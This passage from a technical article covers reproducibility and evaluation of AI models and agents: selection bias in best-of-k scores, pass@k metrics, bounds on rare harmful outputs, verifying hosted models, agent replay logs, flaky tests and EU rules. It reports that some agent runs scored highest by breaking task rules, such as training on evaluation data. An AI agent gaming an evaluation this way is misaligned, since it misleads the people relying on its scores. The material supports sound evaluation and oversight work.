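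The same bias affects published scores when developers test many versions of a model and report only the best result. Messing cites a report that one developer tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch. Using a sample of Arena matches, Messing estimates that choosing the best of 27 equally good versions would raise the published rating by 45 points with human voters and 56 with a single model as judge. A 56-point lead implies winning about 58% of matches. Averaging scores across three judges and five prompt wordings reduced the expected gain to 32 points.

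The highest-scoring version may be better than the others, but its score will still tend to be too high. Developers can correct this by testing the chosen version again. Zeng and colleagues retested agents modified by two improvement methods on Terminal-Bench. Scores had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points during the improvement process, but in fresh tests the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2.

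Keeping the best result is sensible for someone who wants to use the program. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka selected the best program from several attempts on one set of flights, then scored it on another. Choosing from three attempts raised the typical score by 0.0081, and choosing from ten raised it by 0.0136. So three attempts can produce a better program, even though they aren't enough to show which agent is best.

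However, the highest score may come from cheating. In 10 of the 312 runs, the agent's program broke the task's rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation. These runs produced the seven highest scores. Removing them lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695, so the researchers rejected such programs before choosing the best.

### Success at least once, and success every time

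For an agent that can try a task several times, testers use two measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent attempts a task m times and succeeds c times, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The tester averages these estimates over all tasks. The first formula gives the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success, and the second gives the share that contain only successes.

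Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts. There are 120 ways to choose three of those attempts. Four of these groups contain only failures and 20 contain only successes, so pass@3 is 96.7% and pass^3 is 16.7%. A simpler estimate of pass^3 is 0.6³, or 21.6%, but it is too high on average. The formulas above are correct on average if the attempts are independent.

Two agents with the same average accuracy can score differently on both pass@3 and pass^3. An agent that always solves half its tasks and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. An agent that solves each task half the time scores 87.5% on pass@3 and 12.5% on pass^3.

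Bjarnason and colleagues found large gaps between the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts and the share solved all five times. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at temperature 1 solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% all five times. For Devstral-2 on nano-agent at temperature 0.2, the figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%.

Pass@k is suitable when someone can retry and recognise a success, such as when searching for a proof that Lean will check. If an agent does the same job repeatedly with nobody to catch its mistakes, such as preparing a company's weekly payroll, pass^k is more suitable. Estimating pass^k directly requires at least k attempts at each task, so ten test runs are too few to directly estimate the chance of 52 correct payrolls in a row.

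### Rare harmful outputs

A model's greedy answer can be harmless even if its sampled answers sometimes are not. Testing the greedy answers to more prompts doesn't solve this problem, because it only estimates how often greedy answers are harmful. Suppose 10,000 prompts each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful answer when sampled, and all the greedy answers are harmless. If users sample one answer to each prompt, they will get about ten harmful answers.

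If 1,000 sampled answers to one prompt are all harmless, the 3/n rule puts the risk of a harmful answer below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At that upper limit, a million people sending the prompt would get about 3,000 harmful answers. The risk could also be zero, which is the lower end of the exact binomial interval.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, found a way to prove that the risk is above a certain level even when ordinary sampling finds nothing. Their method searches for harmful answers and adds up their probabilities:

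1. Starting from the prompt, compute the probabilities of the possible next tokens.
2. Extend the partial answer that looks most promising, based on its probability and on how closely the model's internal activity resembles its activity during known harmful answers.
3. Check each new partial answer with a classifier, a program that labels text as harmful or harmless.
4. If the text is harmful, add its probability to a running total and stop extending it.
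5. Repeat until the computing budget runs out.

Suppose the model starts an answer with an unusual token once in 1,000 tries, and two harmful continuations have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 after that token. The probability of getting one of these two answers is 0.001 × (0.2 + 0.1), or 0.0003. The true risk is at least this high, because the two answers are different and any harmful answers the search missed could only add to the total. A poor search therefore gives a less useful bound, but still a valid one. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of these two.

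In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive, with a budget of 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and put an upper limit of 5.2% on the risk. The search proved a lower limit of about 1 in 2.4 million. The true risk could therefore lie anywhere between two limits that differ by a factor of more than 100,000. For another model, Phi-4, the lower limits were at most about 1 in 30 trillion, too small to mean much in practice.

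The lower limit can show that a model is not perfectly safe, but only an upper limit can show that the risk is acceptably small. The method also makes several assumptions:

- The limit applies to one prompt and one group of sampling settings.
- The classifier must be right. In three of the four experiments, it simply looked for certain words, so it could have flagged a harmless answer that mentioned one of them.
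- Later text can't make a harmful answer harmless, for example by correcting it.
- The tester needs the model's token probabilities and internal activity, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

Rare risks are even harder to estimate when an agent has to complete several steps to cause harm. Testers sometimes divide a dangerous task into milestones and start the agent just before each one. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a task with four milestones where the agent fails all ten tests at each. They calculate how many attempts at individual milestones the agent could make in real use while testers remain 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the whole task is no more than 1%.

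If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the 40 failed tests cover 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same tests cover only 10. The test results are consistent with a success rate of about 9% at each milestone. At that rate, the chance of passing four milestones in a row is only about 1 in 17,000, but an agent that keeps its progress needs just four successes, not necessarily in a row.

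Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the tests, whatever has happened before. An agent that learns from its failures, or gets help from a user, could break this assumption, and the 40 tests can't show whether it will.

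## Which engineering tasks need identical output

Once testers know how much a tool's output varies, they have to decide whether the variation matters. Two copies of a bank's records must match to the last bit, while someone drafting a letter needs only one good draft. Many tasks fall in between, and it usually takes less work to require only as much consistency as the task needs.

### Copies that have to match

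Banks, cloud services and blockchains keep the same records on several computers in case one fails. In a common design, every computer starts from the same state and applies the same commands in the same order, so each command must have exactly the same effect on every computer. If a command gives a customer a random discount code and each computer draws its own, the copies of the records no longer match, and any later command that uses the code will make them differ further. Engineers avoid this by having one computer draw the code and send it to the others as part of the command, which still allows the system to make random choices.

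Reproducible builds also need bit-for-bit identical output. As Hatta explains, the Debian, Tails and NixOS projects have worked hard on them because published source code doesn't protect users if an attacker controls the server that compiles it. If several people compile the source independently and all get the official file, an attacker who tampered with that file would have had to compromise their machines too. Developers also have to remove harmless differences, such as a build time stored in the file, because they would hide a malicious one.

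Few AI models meet this standard. Because training runs rarely match bit for bit, outsiders can't confirm that a model's published weights came from its published code and data.

### Checking another company's computation

The simplest way to check a computation is to repeat it on a trusted machine and compare the results. This works for a language model if the company running it and the checker use the same hardware, software and batch-invariant kernels, which are slower than standard ones. But companies that host open models use different GPUs and software, so an honest company's output will often differ from the checker's.

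A host can save money by quantising a model, which means storing its numbers in fewer bits, but this usually lowers quality somewhat. Hosts also make mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went undetected for weeks. Some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

Their method, Token-DiFR, relies on a form of sampling that adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from the right distribution and the program multiplies them by the temperature, each token has the same probability as in ordinary sampling. The check works as follows:

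1. The host and the checker agree on a seed, so both can compute the same random numbers.
2. The host generates an answer.
3. The checker feeds the prompt and the answer into a trusted copy of the model, which computes the scores for every position in one pass.
4. At each position, the checker finds the token it would have picked and calculates how far that token's total exceeds the total for the host's token. This margin is zero if the tokens are the same.
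5. The checker caps very large margins, averages the margins over many tokens, and compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs.

In the customer-support example, "look up" scored 2.5, "escalate" 1.35 and "deny" −1.0. Suppose the shared seed adds 0.2, 1.3 and 0.4, giving totals of 2.70, 2.65 and −0.6, so the checker would pick "look up". If the host picked "escalate", the gap between the two totals is only 0.05, which rounding could explain. If the host picked "deny", the gap is 3.3, which is far too large for rounding to explain.

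More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest hosts and the checker. With 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model quantised to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. Smaller changes, such as storing only the attention step's saved results in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

The method is weaker when the threshold has to allow for several kinds of hardware that honest hosts might use. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on two types of GPU, the average margin could not be used to reliably detect that a host had used a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1. Giving more weight to rare large margins solved this problem.

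The shared seed also makes cheating harder. A simpler check measures how probable the host's tokens are under the original model. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that check by adjusting a quantised model's temperature until the average probability looked right, but Token-DiFR still detected the quantised model. The checker needs a copy of the model, so outsiders can use Token-DiFR only on open models. At temperature zero, they don't need a shared seed.

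### Replaying one run

A record-and-replay tool lets a programmer repeat a run that crashed:

1. While the program runs, the tool records everything that reaches it from outside, such as keystrokes, network messages, clock readings and random numbers. It also records when the operating system switches between tasks.
2. After a crash, the programmer restores the program's starting state.
3. The tool runs the program again and supplies the recorded values at the same points.
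4. The tool switches between tasks at the same moments as before.
5. The programmer can pause anywhere, inspect the memory, and repeat the run as often as necessary.

The program recomputes everything else, so the recording can be small. *Themis* (2026) reports that recording with a former VMware feature of this kind, which handled one virtual processor, added only about 5% to the running time. If several processors share memory, the tool must also reproduce the order in which they use it, which can be much slower.

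Deterministic simulation testing avoids the need to record outside events by simulating them:

1. The programmers replace the real clock, network and disks with simulated ones.
2. The simulator uses a seeded random number generator to decide which messages arrive late or get lost and which machines crash.
3. It runs the system's processes one at a time in an order fixed by the seed and the program.
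4. When no process has anything to do, it moves the simulated clock forward to the next event.
5. If a check fails, the simulator reports the seed, and the programmer repeats the run with more logging.

Skipping idle time makes these tests fast. The simulator in *Formal Model Guided Conformance Testing for Blockchains* (2025) runs tests in seconds or minutes that would otherwise take hours or days. Adding logging also needn't change the order of events, because logging takes no simulated time. The crash is therefore less likely than with the randomising compiler to disappear when the programmer investigates it.

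One overlooked source of variation can make a failure impossible to repeat. *Event-Driven Simulation for Rapid Iterative Development of Distributed Space Flight Software* (2025) describes a check for such variation, in which the developers draw one last random number at the end of each simulation and compare it between runs. If one run used more random numbers than another, the last numbers will almost certainly differ. A match is weaker evidence, because two runs can use the same number of random numbers and still differ, so the developers also inspected the outputs. In December 2023, their checks found a violation of repeatability, which they investigated as a high priority.

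BioDynaMo, a parallel program that simulates large numbers of individuals such as cells, gives each thread (a stream of work on a processor) its own random number generator, so the numbers a cell receives depend on which thread updates it and when. According to *Design and Analysis of an Extreme-Scale, High-Performance, and Modular Agent-Based Simulation Platform* (2025), most parallel runs are only statistically reproducible. That may be enough for a scientific conclusion, but it makes debugging harder. Giving each cell its own generator would remove the largest source of variation.

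### What to log when an agent runs

An AI agent often calls a model on another company's computers, where the agent's developer can't fix the seed, the version or the other requests in the batch. The developer can still make the rest of the agent repeatable by recording the model's replies. A useful log contains:

- the model's version, and the provider's system fingerprint if there is one
- the full text sent to the model, including instructions and tool descriptions
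- the settings the developer requested and the settings the software actually sent
- every tool call and its result, in order
- every output from the model
- the version of the agent's own program, and the initial state of any files or databases it can change

*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends recording both versions of the settings and warns that a recorded seed doesn't guarantee that a service will repeat its answer.

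Logging the full prompt matters because software may add text to it without the user noticing. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts a date. When their tests ran past midnight, the date in the prompt changed, and this alone made up to 37.6% of the model's outputs differ between GPUs. The differences looked like hardware variation until the researchers kept the date constant. Comparing logged prompts would have revealed the cause.

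The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) replays a run by hashing each request to the model or a tool and returning the reply recorded for that hash. In strict mode, the replay fails if the agent departs from the record, for example because it reads the current time. Permissive mode can miss a clock reading. A successful strict replay shows that the agent's own program is repeatable when it receives the same replies. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) points out that such a replay doesn't require the live model to be deterministic.

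A saved state can be incomplete even when every saved byte is correct. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports tests that restored snapshots of tasks in which tools failed at random, using a fixed list of actions instead of a language model. After the restoration, events differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases in one setting and 20 of 24 in another, because the original run had already used part of the random number sequence and the restored copies started it again from the beginning. The copies could agree with one another and still all be wrong, so only a comparison with a separate full run exposed the mistake. Saving the random number generator's position in the snapshot fixed the problem.

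Recorded replies can reproduce an old failure, but they may not be enough to test a repair. If the developer changes the instructions, the agent may send requests that have no recorded reply, and the developer then has to call the live model. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports how often the actions in such a replay match the original ones.

Audits depend mainly on the log. Suppose an agent rejects a loan application in March and the applicant complains in September. The auditor needs to know what information the agent received, what it answered and what it did, all of which the log can record. Running the prompt again would be "a new experiment", as *NovaFabric* (2026) puts it, because the provider may have changed the model. A second rejection wouldn't prove what happened in March.

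However, the log can't show whether the rejection was a likely answer or a fluke. Finding out requires running the same model repeatedly. The auditor also has to know that nobody has altered the log. One precaution is to include a hash of each entry in the next one and regularly give the latest hash to an outsider. Protecting privacy can make the log less complete. *Chronicle* (2026) removes sensitive values before saving anything, which protects customers but could remove the number that explains a decision.

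### Flaky tests and retries

Many software teams use continuous integration, in which a server runs the tests whenever a programmer proposes a change. If a test is flaky, meaning it can pass or fail on the same code, its failure may have nothing to do with the change. Common causes of flakiness include race conditions, reliance on outside services, and data left behind by earlier tests.

*Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) cites a study of the testing service Travis CI in which 18% of test-suite runs failed and 13% of those failures were flaky, so about 2 runs in 100 failed because of flaky tests. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) cites a range of 2% to 16% for the share of failures in large projects that are flaky. If each of a suite's 1,000 tests independently has even a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing for no good reason, almost 10% of runs will contain a false alarm.

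The main cost of flaky tests is programmers' time. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) cites an industrial study in which flaky tests took up at least 2.5% of developers' productive time, or about an hour a week, while the cost of rerunning tests was negligible. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) cites what is probably the same study, in which repairs alone took 1.28% of developers' time and cost $2,250 a month. In *FlakyGuard* (2025), 19 developers estimated that an automatic repair tool saved them between one hour and four days per flaky test.

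Repairs may take less work than these figures suggest, because flaky tests often share a cause and one fix could repair several of them. Parry and colleagues studied 810 flaky tests and found that 75% belonged to groups that tended to fail together, with an average of 13.5 tests per group.

Many teams rerun a failed test and accept the change if any of three tries passes. This stops most false alarms but also hides real faults. If a fault appears in half of all runs, all three tries fail with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%, so the faulty program passes 87.5% of the time.

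| How often the fault appears | Passes a single run | Passes if any of three tries succeeds | Passes only if all three tries succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of runs | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 10% of runs | 90% | 99.9% | 72.9% |
| 1% of runs | 99% | 99.9999% | 97.0% |

A test may be flaky because the program itself is faulty. If the fault is a race condition like the one that stopped Remote Agent, the test would almost certainly pass on a retry. The three-try rule measures pass@3, the chance that at least one of three runs succeeds, but users need the program to work every time.

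Retries make sense when the cause of a failure is clearly outside the program, such as a download server that is briefly unavailable. They are also a quick way to confirm that a test is flaky. In either case, the team should record the first failure and investigate tests that often need a second try.

### Fixed and fresh seeds

Teams can avoid many flaky results from random tests by using fixed seeds before merging a change into the shared code and different seeds at other times. A new failure with the fixed seeds usually comes from the change, but it can occasionally come from an old fault, because a change that makes the program draw an extra random number also changes all the later draws.

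A test that always uses the same seed always tries the same inputs. Suppose it tries 100 inputs per run, and a fault affects 1 input in 1,000. The first run has a 90% chance of missing the fault, and if it does, every repeat with the same seed will miss it too. The team should also run the tests on a schedule, such as every night, with a fresh seed for each run. After 30 nights, the chance of having missed the fault falls to about 5%.

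The server should save the seed and the code version for every failure, and add the failing input to the fixed tests. Programmers shouldn't try other seeds until the test passes, because that hides faults, as a retry does.

For variation that doesn't come from a seed, AI Alliance's *Testing Problems Caused by Generative AI Nondeterminism* recommends replacing the source of the variation with a test double, a stand-in that always responds the same way. For example, a test of a chatbot's payment code can use one that always returns the same model reply. This tests how the code handles that reply, but doesn't measure how often the real model would give it.

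### Regression tests for agents

When a team changes an agent's instructions or model, it usually wants to know whether the success rate has fallen. Individual answers can differ as long as the agent still succeeds often enough. Bhardwaj's testing system, AgentAssay, runs the agent many times and calculates a 95% confidence interval for its success rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

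The table shows some results for an agent that has to succeed at least 85% of the time.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 78.6% to 95.7% | Inconclusive |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82.6% to 94.5% | Inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |
| 35 of 50 | 70% | 56.2% to 80.9% | Fail |

An ordinary test would have to call each of the first two results a pass or a fail. But good agents may often get an inconclusive verdict. With 200 runs, an agent needs at least 180 successes to pass, so one with a true success rate of 90% will pass only slightly more than half the time. Testers who want to stop early should use AgentAssay's sequential test instead of rechecking the interval after each run.

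AgentAssay can also compare a new version with an old one, and it reports a failure only if the drop in pass rate is statistically significant and large enough to matter. Detecting a drop from 90% to 80% takes 215 runs of each version by Bhardwaj's formula, if the tester accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop.

Testing many tasks makes false alarms more likely. If the agent hasn't changed and each of 50 independent tasks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 92%. AgentAssay therefore counts the most significant result only if its p-value (the chance of a difference at least that large between equally good versions) is at most 0.05/50, or 0.001. The next smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/49, and so on.

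The cost of repeated runs depends mainly on the agent. Bhardwaj estimates that 100 runs on each of 50 tasks would cost $25,000 to $75,000, at $5 to $15 per run. But the 7,605 runs in Bhardwaj's own experiments cost $227, or about 3 cents each.

AgentAssay can reduce the number of runs by comparing how the agent works as well as whether it succeeds. It summarises each run in a few numbers, based on details such as which tools the agent used. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this method detected 86% of changes in behaviour, while pass-or-fail results detected none. But a change in behaviour may be harmless, so someone still has to check whether the agent has become worse.

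Teams should also repeat these tests when they haven't changed anything themselves. Bhardwaj gives the example of an agent that sends 93% of customer requests to the right department on Monday but only 71% on Wednesday, because the provider has updated the model without telling anyone.

### When any valid output will do

Identical output would hinder a search for a proof that Lean accepts, because ten copies of a failed proof are no more useful than one. A writer choosing among several drafts also wants them to differ.

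Load balancing, which spreads requests among several servers, also works well with random choices. If 100 programs all send their next request to the server that was least busy a second ago, they may overload it. Picking servers at random spreads the requests out. Users don't care which server answers, as long as the answer is acceptable. Engineers may still log each choice to help investigate failures.

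### What regulators require

The EU's AI Act sets rules for high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices. Its *Article 15* requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which developers may achieve with backup systems.

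None of this explicitly requires identical output. Under the most natural reading, "consistently" applies to the level of accuracy and the other two qualities. A system could therefore comply even if its answers vary, provided its accuracy stays high enough, and could fail to comply if it repeats the same mistakes. Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, which supports audits without requiring the system to repeat its answers.

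The details are not settled. According to the European Parliament's page *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had come out by October 2026, and it covers quality management.

PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates, has published *Annex 22*, a draft European rule for medicine factories. It says that AI models which might give different outputs for identical inputs "should not be used" in applications that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It also excludes all large language models from these applications, although one that uses greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels can give identical outputs on a fixed installation. In less critical work, qualified staff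 must make sure the outputs are suitable.

The ban may not remain in the final version. The draft drew about 1,300 comments and was not final on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The European Medicines Agency's page *Good manufacturing practice* shows that the agency held a workshop in the summer of 2026 and asked experts how the rule could accommodate models with varying output.

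Pharmaceutical Online also describes a mistake that determinism would not have prevented. A drug company used an AI tool to rate the risk of manufacturing problems. The tool was trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, and it relied on words such as "sterile". At a packaging site, where reports lacked those words, it never rated a problem as high risk, even when it should have. The people who approved the ratings found each one plausible and noticed the pattern only when they compared several months of results. The draft's other requirements, such as representative test data and performance at least as good as that of the process the model replaces, address this kind of error more directly than the ban on varying output.

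### Matching the control to the task

| Task | Sameness needed | Control | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping copies of records in step | Identical bits | Same commands in the same order, with each random choice made once | Coordination between computers |
| Checking a compiled program against its source | Identical bits | Reproducible build | Removing every source of variation, including harmless ones |
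| Checking a host's language model | Identical bits, or nearly identical tokens | Exact repetition, or Token-DiFR | A trusted copy of the model and extra computing |
| Debugging a crash | A repeat of one run | Record-and-replay or deterministic simulation | Slower runs while recording, or building a simulator |
| Auditing an agent | A complete record of one run | Tamper-evident log | Storage and privacy protection |
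| Testing a change before merging | The same test inputs | Fixed seeds and test doubles | Faults outside those inputs go unnoticed |
| Searching for new faults | Varied inputs, repeatable failures | Fresh seeds, with every failing seed and input saved | Regular computing time |
| Checking whether an agent has become worse | Stable success rates | Repeated runs with pass, fail and inconclusive verdicts | Often hundreds of runs per version |
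| Proof search, drafting, load balancing | Any valid output | A checker, a human reader or monitoring | Checking each result |
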